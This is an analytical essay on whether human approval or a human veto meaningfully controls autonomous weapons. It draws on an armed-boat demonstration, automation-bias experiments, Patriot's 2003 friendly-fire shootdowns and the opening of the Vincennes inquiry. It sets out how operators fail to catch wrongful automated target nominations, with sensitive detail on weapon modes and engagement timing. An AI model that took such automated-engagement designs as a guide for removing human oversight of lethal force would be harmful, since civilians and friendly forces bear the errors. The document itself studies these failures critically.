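BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, demonstrated such an approval on a fast boat in 2026. According to Naval Today, which relied on the company's own account, BAE installed its Nautomate control software on a P38, a 14-metre, 60-knot intercept craft from the Omani builder Der'a. In the first of two scenarios, the boat patrolled an area, and the software picked out a simulated threat vessel by itself and pursued it. In the second, the boat carried a Seahawk, a remotely operated gun mount from the British firm MSI (unrelated to the American vessel of that name). A human operator identified the target as a threat and authorised the attack. The software then aimed the gun and fired from about one kilometre away.

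Naval Today does not describe the operator's screen, but earlier BAE boats suggest what was on it. Janes lists a thermal imager, a low-light television camera and a laser rangefinder on one boat's Seahawk mount. I-Connect007's *Autonomous Naval Technologies in the Solent Demonstrated* describes an older demonstration in which a command team in a building 9 km away identified a "threat boat" from live pictures sent by an uncrewed boat. A combat management system also combined information from several uncrewed vehicles into one picture for the team. The P38's operator may therefore have had a video image, a heat image and the distance to the target.

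That is enough to confirm that there is a boat and roughly what kind it is. It is much weaker evidence of whose boat it is or what its crew have been doing, and whether an attack is lawful often depends on those facts. The table shows which facts an operator can check with the armed boat's own sensors and which need another source.

| What the operator has to confirm | Evidence from the armed boat | Evidence from elsewhere |
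|---|---|---|
| There is one vessel at that position | Radar track, camera image | Radar on another ship or an aircraft |
| The software has the right type | Camera and heat images | Pictures from another angle |
| Which vessel it is, and whose | Markings on the hull, AIS | The crew's answer to a radio call, lists of notified hospital ships |
| Its conduct makes it a lawful target | Its movements since the boat detected it | Days of tracking, intercepted messages, a boarding team's report |
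| No protected people are close by | The camera's view around the target | An aircraft overhead |

Evidence in the middle column can show the operator that the software has misread an accurate picture. If the picture itself is misleading, the operator usually needs something from the right-hand column.

Some operators will be unable to see the target from the boat. During the naval exercise RIMPAC 2026, an uncrewed Saildrone Surveyor fired two missiles off Hawaii using relayed targeting data for a simulated fast craft, according to TechRadar's *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat* (2026). People made the decision to fire, using a remotely operated combat system. The missile has an effective range of 18 km, far beyond the horizon of a camera close to the water. Anyone who approves a shot from a small boat at that range is therefore judging data from another sensor.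 This data can help if it adds to what the boat's own sensors detect, but often it will be the only evidence.

### What the approval permits

An approval can cover anything from a single shot to an afternoon of attacks. BAE says the operator's authorisation on the P38 allowed the gun to fire only at the designated target. That permission is fairly narrow, but the operator does less than on an earlier BAE boat, the Pacific 950, which could navigate autonomously while the weapon stayed "firmly under a human operator's control", according to The Engineer's *BAE Systems demonstrates unmanned armed boat*. Both boats have a human in the loop, but on the P38 the software aims and fires after the human has decided.

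BAE presents this as an improvement in shooting. The company reports direct hits from one kilometre, whereas a former Royal Marine who worked the gun by hand had to approach to about 500 metres for comparable results. The system also used less ammunition and kept up its performance at speed in rough water. These are real military advantages if the figures hold up, but firing from farther away makes the target harder to identify. Through the same lens, a vessel looks twice as wide at 500 metres as at a kilometre, so its image covers four times as many pixels. The Marine had to get that closer view to shoot as well as the system, and at 60 knots the approach would also have given him about 16 more seconds to change his mind.

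Approving a "designated target" also raises a technical problem. The operator designates a boat, but the software follows a track, its running estimate of where that boat is. If two boats cross in heavy spray and the software continues the track on the wrong one, the gun may fire at a vessel that nobody approved as a target. A careful design would cancel the approval whenever the software lost the target, even briefly, and make the operator look again. It would also limit how many rounds each approval covers and how many minutes it lasts. Naval Today's report covers none of these limits. BAE Systems lists an operator emergency stop among Nautomate's safety features, but it would help here only if it also stops the gun.

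At the other extreme, a commander might approve attacks on "hostile fast boats in this area until 1800". Under the definition used here, this does not put a human in the loop, because no one has approved the attack on any particular boat.

The demonstration is weak evidence about the operator's judgment. The target was a simulated threat, and Naval Today doesn't mention any fishing boat or ferry that the operator had to reject as a target. BAE reported range, hits and ammunition, which measure only how well the system shoots. To test the safeguard, evaluators would have to present the operator with wrongly chosen targets and count how many the operator rejected.

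### Two hundred contacts

An illustrative calculation shows why that count matters. A system watches 200 contacts in a strait, of which 4 are lawful targets. It finds 95% of the lawful targets and wrongly nominates 2% of the other 196 vessels. On average the operator then receives

4 × 0.95 = 3.8 right nominations and 196 × 0.02 = 3.9 wrong ones.

The software has sorted about 98% of the contacts correctly, yet half of its nominations are wrong because lawful targets are so rare. A small error rate among the 196 other vessels produces as many nominations as near-perfect detection among the four lawful targets. If 100 of the 200 contacts were lawful targets, the same software would make 95 right nominations and 2 wrong ones. A navy that tested it on such a mixture could badly overestimate how reliable its nominations would be in a busy strait.

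An operator who catches 70% of the wrong nominations lets through 1.2 wrongful attacks, while one who catches 40% lets through 2.4. In both cases, a navy could truthfully say that a human approved every attack. The table adds three more cases, also with invented figures.

| Case | Wrong nominations | Share the operator catches | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fires without approval | 3.9 | none | 3.9 |
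| Operator catches most errors | 3.9 | 70% | 1.2 |
| Operator catches fewer errors | 3.9 | 40% | 2.4 |
| Software makes half as many errors, operator catches fewer | 2.0 | 40% | 1.2 |
| Software uses a stricter setting, without approval | 1.0 | none | 1.0 |

In the fourth case, the engineers have halved the software's errors, but the operator has come to trust the software and catches 40% of its errors instead of 70%. The number of wrongful attacks is the same as before the improvement.

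The last case matters when commanders choose how readily the software nominates targets. If an operator checks each nomination, commanders may accept a loose setting that finds more enemy boats and rely on the operator to reject the mistakes. A strict setting would probably miss more lawful targets, so a commander might not choose it. But if the strict setting would wrongly select only 0.5% of the other vessels, the supervised system on the loose setting attacks slightly more illegitimate targets than the unsupervised system on the strict one. Requiring approval is certain to reduce wrongful attacks only if nobody loosens the setting because of it.

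Operators also reject correct nominations. An operator who rejected every nomination would catch all the errors but make the weapon useless, so the share of errors an operator catches means little unless we also know how many lawful attacks that operator rejected.

### When operator and software share the same data

The same operator could produce both the 70% and the 40% without any change in care, because wrong nominations have different causes. Sometimes the picture is clear but the software misreads it, for instance by labelling a trawler's crane as a missile launcher. A person who looks at the picture will often notice the mistake. At other times the evidence itself is misleading, as when haze hides the nets on a fishing boat or a false AIS position places a freighter among warships. An operator with only the same evidence is likely to draw the same wrong conclusion as the software.

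Say the operator catches 90% of the first sort of error and 10% of the second. If three quarters of the wrong nominations are misreadings of clear pictures, the overall catch rate is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If only three eighths are, it falls to 0.40, although the operator is as alert as before. Better software therefore has a drawback for the operator as well as a benefit. Engineers can train a program not to confuse cranes with launchers, but no training will let it detect nets that the camera never recorded. The remaining errors will tend to be ones the operator cannot see either.

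For the same reason, multiplying the two error rates wrongly assumes that operator and software err independently. If the software wrongly nominates 2% of civilian vessels and a person working alone would wrongly accept 30% of them, multiplication gives 0.6%. That figure holds only if the vessels that fool the software are no harder than average for a person to identify, and they usually will be harder when both rely on the same data.

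### Automation bias

People who work with automated aids sometimes give the machine's output more weight than it deserves, or don't check it enough against other evidence. This tendency is called automation bias.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two types. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as the nomination of a ferry as a target. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Both can happen when an operator approves attacks. If the software normally flags hospital ships but misses one, an operator who has come to rely on the flag may approve the attack without looking for a red cross.

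Early military work on the problem concerned the Tactical Tomahawk, an American naval cruise missile that controllers can send to a new target in flight. A controller may have several in the air at once. In a 2004 paper on automation bias in time-critical decision aids, Cummings describes a simulated workstation for this job. One screen shows the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for launch, impact and remaining fuel, and the other helps the controller choose a new target. Tests of a rough prototype aid for that choice showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

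In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the existing experiments and found that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An operator who only judges nominations is therefore in a much better position than one who is also steering a boat and answering the radio. A laboratory test of a navy's software on people with a single task could overstate how well operators will do at sea.

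### Experiments on identifying military targets

Most of this research took place outside military settings. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task closer to the one here. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an initial answer, and in most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and randomized whether it was correct.

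People with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most often, after 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

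Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. The participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct rounds out of five when guessing between two answers would average 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that the experimenters describe as tested. The experiment is better evidence about who relies on AI than about how often a competent operator would approve a wrongful attack.

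*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a newer experiment, which gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. The analysis of automation bias used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it in 8.3% of cases and the comparison group in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores, age and attitudes to AI.

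Cadets might miss 10% or more of wrong nominations, because the study counted participants as following wrong advice only if they switched to it. Those who had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI recommended it weren't counted. The analysis seems to have included such cases, because 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, 44% of them with AI advice, would make about 519 trials, and Kahn and colleagues counted 516. At sea, an operator who mistakes a coastguard launch for an enemy boat, and then sees the software identify it the same way, will approve the attack.

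A rough calculation can include those people. Cadets answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly, so perhaps 23% would start with the wrong answer and keep it when the AI agreed. Adding the 8.3% who switched to the wrong answer gives about 31%, so cadets would catch about 69% of wrong identifications. The public sample was right in only 52% of practice rounds, which gives a catch rate of about 34% by the same method. Both estimates are probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit. In each group, people's own misidentifications account for more of the missed errors than deference to AI does, so eliminating automation bias would still leave most of those errors.

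Kahn and colleagues also report that about 45% of trials in both groups were cases of algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct advice. If this count also includes rounds where correct advice matched the participant's first answer, participants rejected nothing in many of these trials. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. It would be unwise to cite the 45% as proof that operators will refuse too many lawful attacks.

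Neither experiment asked participants to judge a moving vessel with lives at stake and a commander waiting, and both tested only errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues describe theirs as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there is little other evidence to compare it with.

### Are people and AI better together?

Supporters of human approval often argue that a person and a machine will correct each other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in fields such as medicine and the detection of fake reviews. They reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

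Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger when the task was to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as it is when a person approves or rejects an attack. The outcome depended on whether people or AI were better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, AI alone correctly identified 73% of fake and genuine hotel reviews, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81%, and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

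In *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up on newer systems, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Much as before, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also excluded simple classifiers, so many target-recognition programs would fall outside the analysis.

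Even if the software is better than the operator, the averages do not support removing the operator from decisions to attack. They mostly measure overall performance, which may count both refusing a right nomination and accepting a wrong one as errors. An operator in the loop can only remove attacks from the software's list, not add any. If the software's settings stay the same, requiring approval can therefore reduce wrongful attacks or leave them unchanged, but cannot increase them. Any loss of performance comes from lawful attacks that the operator refused. That loss may matter a great deal to a navy, but it does not harm the crew of a neutral freighter.

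The bird pictures are a better guide to what makes approval work. Operators add most when they can do part of the job better than the software. At sea, they are more likely to outperform it at judging a vessel's status than at recognising its hull shape.

### What might help the operator

Designers often propose showing operators how certain the software is, so that they can concentrate on doubtful nominations. In the 2024 analysis, showing confidence levels or explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. The 2026 analysis found that people with AI outperformed people alone by a larger margin when the AI gave explanations, but this result is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

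Cadets in the West Point experiment did respond to information about reliability. They switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The comparable public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. But correctness was random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Paying attention to a reliability label makes people safer only if the label is true for the waters they are in. For the strait with 200 contacts, the useful label would be "about half of these nominations are wrong", while the manufacturer's brochure might give a figure of 98%.

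Requiring a second source deals with misleading data more directly. Suppose an aircraft's camera would wrongly confirm 10% of the 3.9 wrong nominations and fail to confirm 20% of the 3.8 right ones (both percentages are invented). If no attack could go ahead without the camera's confirmation, 0.4 wrong nominations and 3.0 right ones would remain before the operator refused any. This requirement would lose nearly one lawful target and delay attacks while an aircraft got there.

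The experiments here did not test such a rule, but they offer some indirect support for it. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched more often in the harder rounds, which suggests that people rely on advice when they cannot easily check it. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which the most effective designs made users verify the machine's output independently. The second source has to be separate, so a control room that receives the same boat's video on two screens still has only one source.

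Some evidence suggests that training helps. The cadets, who receive instruction in both military decisions and AI, followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. However, the experimenters did not assign people to training at random, cadets differ from other students in many ways, and the two surveys took place three years apart, in 2022 and 2025. Short courses may also carry a risk, because Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users. It also compares Airbus and Boeing and finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, so a navy cannot expect training to make up for a bad display.

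Practice with reliable software may teach operators to trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 correct nominations in training has had no practice at refusing one. Instructors could insert false nominations into exercises without warning, much as airports project images of weapons into luggage scans to test screeners. The navy could then also measure how often operators catch false nominations of each kind of protected vessel.

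Another proposal is that operators should judge the contact before they see the software's answer. Every participant in both aircraft experiments did this, so the experiments cannot show how much it helps. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because some participants still gave up the answer they had committed to for a wrong one. The procedure is also harder to arrange on a real console. If the software nominates only contacts that it classifies as hostile, the operator can infer its answer even when the label is hidden. The system would have to mix in contacts that it classifies as harmless and have the operator judge them all. That takes time, which an operator supervising several craft may not have.

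Dividing the work may be more practical. Only 3 of the more than 100 experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain was not statistically significant. The 2026 analysis linked some division of labour to better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of people or AI did better alone, but this finding was again only exploratory. For an armed boat, the software could find and track vessels while the operator worked out whose they were and what they were doing, using reports the software had not processed. The operator would then answer a question the software had not already answered, and would have to write down a reason for the attack before the console accepted an approval.

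## Stopping an attack in time: the human on the loop

With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, and nobody has to write down a reason for it beforehand. An operator who would have refused to approve an attack on a coastguard launch may notice too late to veto it.

### The veto window

Let *T* be the time from the moment the system settles on an attack to the last moment at which anyone can stop it. Some of this time passes before the operator knows anything, because the software has to raise an alert and the operator has to notice it. Call that delay *a*. The veto window is the rest, *T* − *a*. Within it, the operator has to understand the situation (*u*), decide (*d*) and get the order to the weapon (*s*). The time to spare is

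*T* − *a* − *u* − *d* − *s*.

If the result is negative, the attack happens however good the operator's judgment is. Suppose an operator needs 2 seconds to notice an alert, 10 to understand it, 5 to decide and 1 to send the order (invented figures). The total is 18 seconds, so this operator cannot stop an attack for which *T* is shorter.

*T* depends partly on the weapon. Nobody can call back a shell, so for a gun *T* ends when the gun fires. For a missile that accepts an order to abort, or an explosive boat that can still turn away, *T* lasts until shortly before impact.

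### Defence against missiles and fast boats

The usual argument for letting a system fire without approval is that a ship under attack has no time to wait for a human. The time it does have is roughly

(detection range − minimum range) ÷ speed,

where the minimum range is the closest distance at which the defence still works. A ship may not see a missile that skims the waves until it is about 25 km away. With a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the horizon formula gives 3.57 × (√20 + √5), or about 24 km, and radar reaches slightly beyond the visible horizon.

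The table gives three illustrative cases for the operator who needs 18 seconds, assuming that nobody can call off a shot once the ship has fired.

| Threat | Longest the ship can wait before firing | Operator's time to spare if the system waits that long | Operator's time to spare if the system fires after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s, seen at 25 km, minimum range 2 km | 77 s | 59 s | −13 s |
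| Missile at 900 m/s, seen at 25 km, minimum range 2 km | 26 s | 8 s | −13 s |
| Boat at 40 knots, seen at 5 km, minimum range 1 km | 194 s | 176 s | −13 s |

The last column is the same for all three threats because a system that fires at once gives the operator no extra time when the attacker is slow. The time available therefore depends on the firing setting as well as on the attacker. A captain may have good reason to fire early, since that leaves time for a second shot if the first misses. Waiting until the last moment would be reckless against the faster missile, but with the boat, the crew could use three minutes to call it by radio, fire a warning shot and look at it through a good camera.

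The three minutes may be misleading, though. In a busy strait, a boat doing 40 knots at a distance of 5 km is not yet a reason to shoot. If it turns towards the ship only when it is 2 km away, the operator has 49 seconds before it reaches the minimum range. An operator who has been following the boat already knows a good deal about it, but one who has just looked up has only those 49 seconds to understand the situation.

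### Attacks on slow ships

An attacker has much more time. Suppose a USV with the Corsair's top speed of 35 knots sets out to ram a freighter that is 20 nautical miles away and moving at 12 knots. The USV takes about 26 minutes to arrive if the two are heading towards each other, and 52 if it has to catch up from behind. If the operator needs 18 seconds and the USV can turn away until 10 seconds before impact, the operator has at least 25 minutes to spare.

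The attacker can usually gain more time as well. Following the freighter for a day at 12 knots would use 288 nautical miles of the Corsair's range, which is more than 1,000. In that time a patrol aircraft could photograph the ship, lawyers could look at its cargo papers, and a warship might get close enough to stop and search it.

If an operator has 25 minutes to veto an attack, that is also enough time to approve it. Requiring approval would not slow this attack, so a navy that wants a human on the loop here needs a reason other than speed. That reason might be a real problem, such as an unreliable radio link or too few operators for its boats.

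Speed does matter in some offensive cases. A submarine on the surface may be about to dive, or an enemy missile boat may be about to fire on a crewed ship, which makes attacking it a form of defence. The USV may itself be under fire and may not survive long enough to receive approval. But a navy that attacks too late usually loses an opportunity or an uncrewed boat, whereas a ship that responds too late to an incoming missile loses some of its crew. Delaying an attack can also lead to deaths, since a submarine that escapes may sink a ship later. Even so, the need for speed is a weaker reason for attacking a vessel before anyone has looked at it than for intercepting a missile.

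The history of American weapons fits this distinction. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, describes the main on-the-loop systems as air defences with an automatic mode for raids large enough to overwhelm their operators. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, is broadly in favour of autonomy in weapons, but his account of offensive weapons that search for their own targets is one of caution. One was an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which entered service in the early 1980s and was never used in combat. If it found no ship where the crew that launched it expected one, it searched the whole area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship at 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles after half an hour, an area of about 700 square nautical miles that may also contain other people's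 ships.

A later weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but defence leaders never put it into service because they thought it too likely to attack the wrong target, especially when it searched a larger area or for longer. According to Work, a data link could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something new to attack. With the link, a person would have had time to check the target.

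### What a crew can stop on Aegis and Phalanx

The Phalanx gun has two main modes. In manual mode, it detects a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires. In automatic mode, it searches for contacts, determines whether they are threats, fires, and checks whether the target is destroyed. The crew can use an override to break off an engagement. NAVSEA, the US Navy command responsible for ship systems, describes such close-in weapons as built to respond faster than humans can to threats seconds from impact. A missile at 300 m/s covers its last 3 km in 10 seconds, so the operator who needs 18 seconds could not use the override in time. In practice, the crew's main decision is whether to switch the gun to automatic, and they have to make it before they know what contacts will appear.

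Aegis, the radar and missile system on American cruisers and destroyers, gives the crew more ways to shape what it does. Operators control its programs through "doctrine statements", which set conditions for the system's behaviour. A statement might cover any aircraft that approaches above a certain speed and does not identify itself as friendly. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) explains that before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the coming mission and prepares packages of semi-automatic and automatic behaviour, which the captain can activate later.

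The board can therefore discuss airliners and hospital helicopters weeks before anyone is under pressure, but it has to guess what the ship will meet. If the packages are wrong for the traffic in a particular strait, the operator on watch has to notice and intervene during an engagement.

The ship as a whole also has a readiness setting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, a naval training slide, describes one in which the firing devices are in place and the commander may choose automatic tracking and engagement. Sailors must still take a few actions before anything can fire. This keeps the ship from firing by default, but that protection ends if someone rushes through those actions.

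The table compares these systems with the Ship Self-Defense System and Patriot. The Ship Self-Defense System links a US Navy ship's sensors and short-range weapons, according to the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. Patriot is the US Army's land-based defence against aircraft and missiles.

| System and mode | What the system does | What the crew can do | Human's place |
|---|---|---|---|
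| Phalanx, manual | Identifies a threat and recommends firing | Fire or hold fire | In the loop |
| Phalanx, automatic | Completes the whole engagement | Override it, if there is time | On the loop, barely |
| Ship Self-Defense System, advisory | Displays a recommendation to engage | Act on it or not | In the loop |
| Ship Self-Defense System, automatic | Fires weapons, jams or launches decoys | Choose the mode beforehand | On the loop if the crew can intervene |
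| Aegis, automatic behaviour active | Engages contacts that meet the set conditions | Override it or return to human control | On the loop |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Prepares the engagement | Authorise it or not; abort the missile in flight | In the loop |
| Patriot, automatic | Fires unless an operator halts it | Halt it; abort the missile in flight | On the loop |

An armed USV could have similar modes, but its operator would be worse placed to choose among them. Aegis and Phalanx protect the ship that carries the crew, who can see the weather and traffic around them and could die if the defence fails. An operator ashore has a narrower view, and has much less reason to leave the automatic mode on because nobody is aboard the boat.

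### Why watching is hard

In 2004 General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls the question in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He answers that nobody should expect operators to stay alert in those conditions. Sustained watching is hard mental work, and people do it badly when nothing unusual happens for hours.

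Operators who are awake and watching the screen can still lack the situation awareness they need to judge an attack. Psychologists use this term for perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. People who steer and aim by hand build this awareness as they work. When software does the work, they lose track of what is happening, and Hawley reports considerable evidence that they are then slower to detect an abnormal situation and to take effective control. He gives no figure for the delay, which probably varies a great deal with the task.

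If understanding took 40 seconds instead of 10, a hypothetical figure, the operator would need 48 seconds in all. With the slower missile and a system that waits as long as it can, that would leave 29 seconds to spare. With the faster missile, the operator would be 22 seconds too late. In the attack on the freighter, the veto window is long enough that the extra half-minute would make no difference, provided that the operator is present and notices the alert.

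Skills also fade over years. According to an Army briefing on the 2003 war, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied". Simulators help less than one might hope because, as Hawley points out, human intervention is most needed in extreme situations, which are the hardest to practise.

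Operators can also interfere too much. In a heavy missile raid, a crew that distrusts the system and checks every shot may let missiles through, and Hawley accepts that such raids require a high level of automation. Operators have to recognize whether a situation calls for them to intervene, and long quiet watches prepare them poorly for that.

### The Tornado

The use of the Patriot missile system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is the best-documented case of supervised automatic fire. The system was on land and the victims were in aircraft, but its crews had the same job as the supervisor of an armed autonomous boat.

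A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the criteria in the computer were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and that the Tornado's descent towards its runway fitted them. The symbol on the screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery.

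Patriot queried the Tornado with an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because of a power failure that gave its pilot and navigator no warning. The Patriot battery could not use a second type of query because it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through another battery's radio and saw less of the surrounding airspace than it should have.

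The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died.

One minute is short, but it is more than three times as long as the hypothetical 18 seconds, and it gave the crew enough time to hold fire. However, they had no information that contradicted the symbol, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the Ministry of Defence, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had waited. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, so telling crews to use the whole window carries a risk. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

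The public accounts leave some doubt about the crew's role. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they approved the shot, whereas Hawley treats the shootdown as a result of relying on automatic operation. If the crew did approve the shot, having a human in the loop also failed to protect the Tornado.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode, in which it would fire unless someone stopped it, but had units put their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

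The arrangement failed on 2 April (Riggs, 2004, *Blue On Blue*), when a Patriot interceptor killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White. Patriot had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, explains that when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at the ghost track. When the interceptor switched on its seeker, it detected White's F/A-18 instead.

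The officer had a veto, and the launchers could not fire without a human order. But the order that removed the safeguard sounded like routine preparation. If firing had required a separate command after "ready", the same misunderstanding would have caused a delay of a few seconds and no deaths. An armed USV needs the same care over any command that changes what it will do if the operator does nothing further.

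An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, although there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. He has a point about time, because an interceptor that averages 1,000 m/s (a round figure for illustration) covers 20 km in 20 seconds, and someone would have had to work out within those seconds that the missile on the screen was a false track. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military investigation traced the incident to operators, including those at two Patriot batteries.

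### What the investigators concluded

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the war: nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the rate of friendly fire as 18%. *Machine Failing* gives 25%, or 3 of 12, because it includes an American F-16 that a Patriot radar had locked on to. The F-16's pilot destroyed the Patriot battery before it could fire, so 18% is the better figure for wrongful shots.

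The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but its way of operating poorly suited to this war. The system was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software, as a heavy missile attack would require. Instead, Patriot engaged enemy missiles only nine times, while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each missile engagement. With two shootdowns, nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft, even though the failure rate, about one in 20,000 flights, might look excellent in a test report. The strait with 200 contacts and four lawful targets has the same problem in a milder form.

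The Defense Science Board also found that the system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley quotes an extract from the full classified report in which the Board called for a move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, with training that includes "unbriefed surprises".

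Hawley trusts the operator less than this recommendation might suggest. He argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, regardless of how it is described in the manual, and that officials have accepted little more than "a warm body" at the console as "positive human control". For supervision to work, he argues, crews must expect the system to be wrong sometimes and become expert by practising on difficult cases, and developers must test the system with its users while they can still change the design. He adds that the Army improved its oversight and training after 2003 but did not lengthen the training much, and that similar errors still occurred in later tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

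Hawley is not a neutral witness, since his account shows that he was right to warn the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But separate investigations by the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about excessive trust. None of the three gives a count of the times a Patriot operator stopped a mistaken engagement, so the shootdowns show how supervision can fail but not how often it works.

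After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot caused no more friendly-fire deaths, and by luck Iraq fired no more missiles for it to stop.

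## How naval crews and their machines decide under time pressure

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided that the aircraft was hostile and turned a key to release the missiles, so the requirement for human approval did not prevent the attack.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team could compare the crew's testimony with tapes of what the ship's Aegis system detected and which buttons many of its operators pressed. Few other records show in such detail how a person came to approve a wrongful attack.

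### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

Iranian gunboats had fired at the Vincennes's helicopter that morning, and the ship opened fire on them at 06:43 GMT. Four minutes later the Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force, and flew towards the ship. At 06:50 one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew follow the sensors and control the weapons.

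| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 47 nautical miles and 900 ft, sending code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 ft | First radio warning, on a military frequency |
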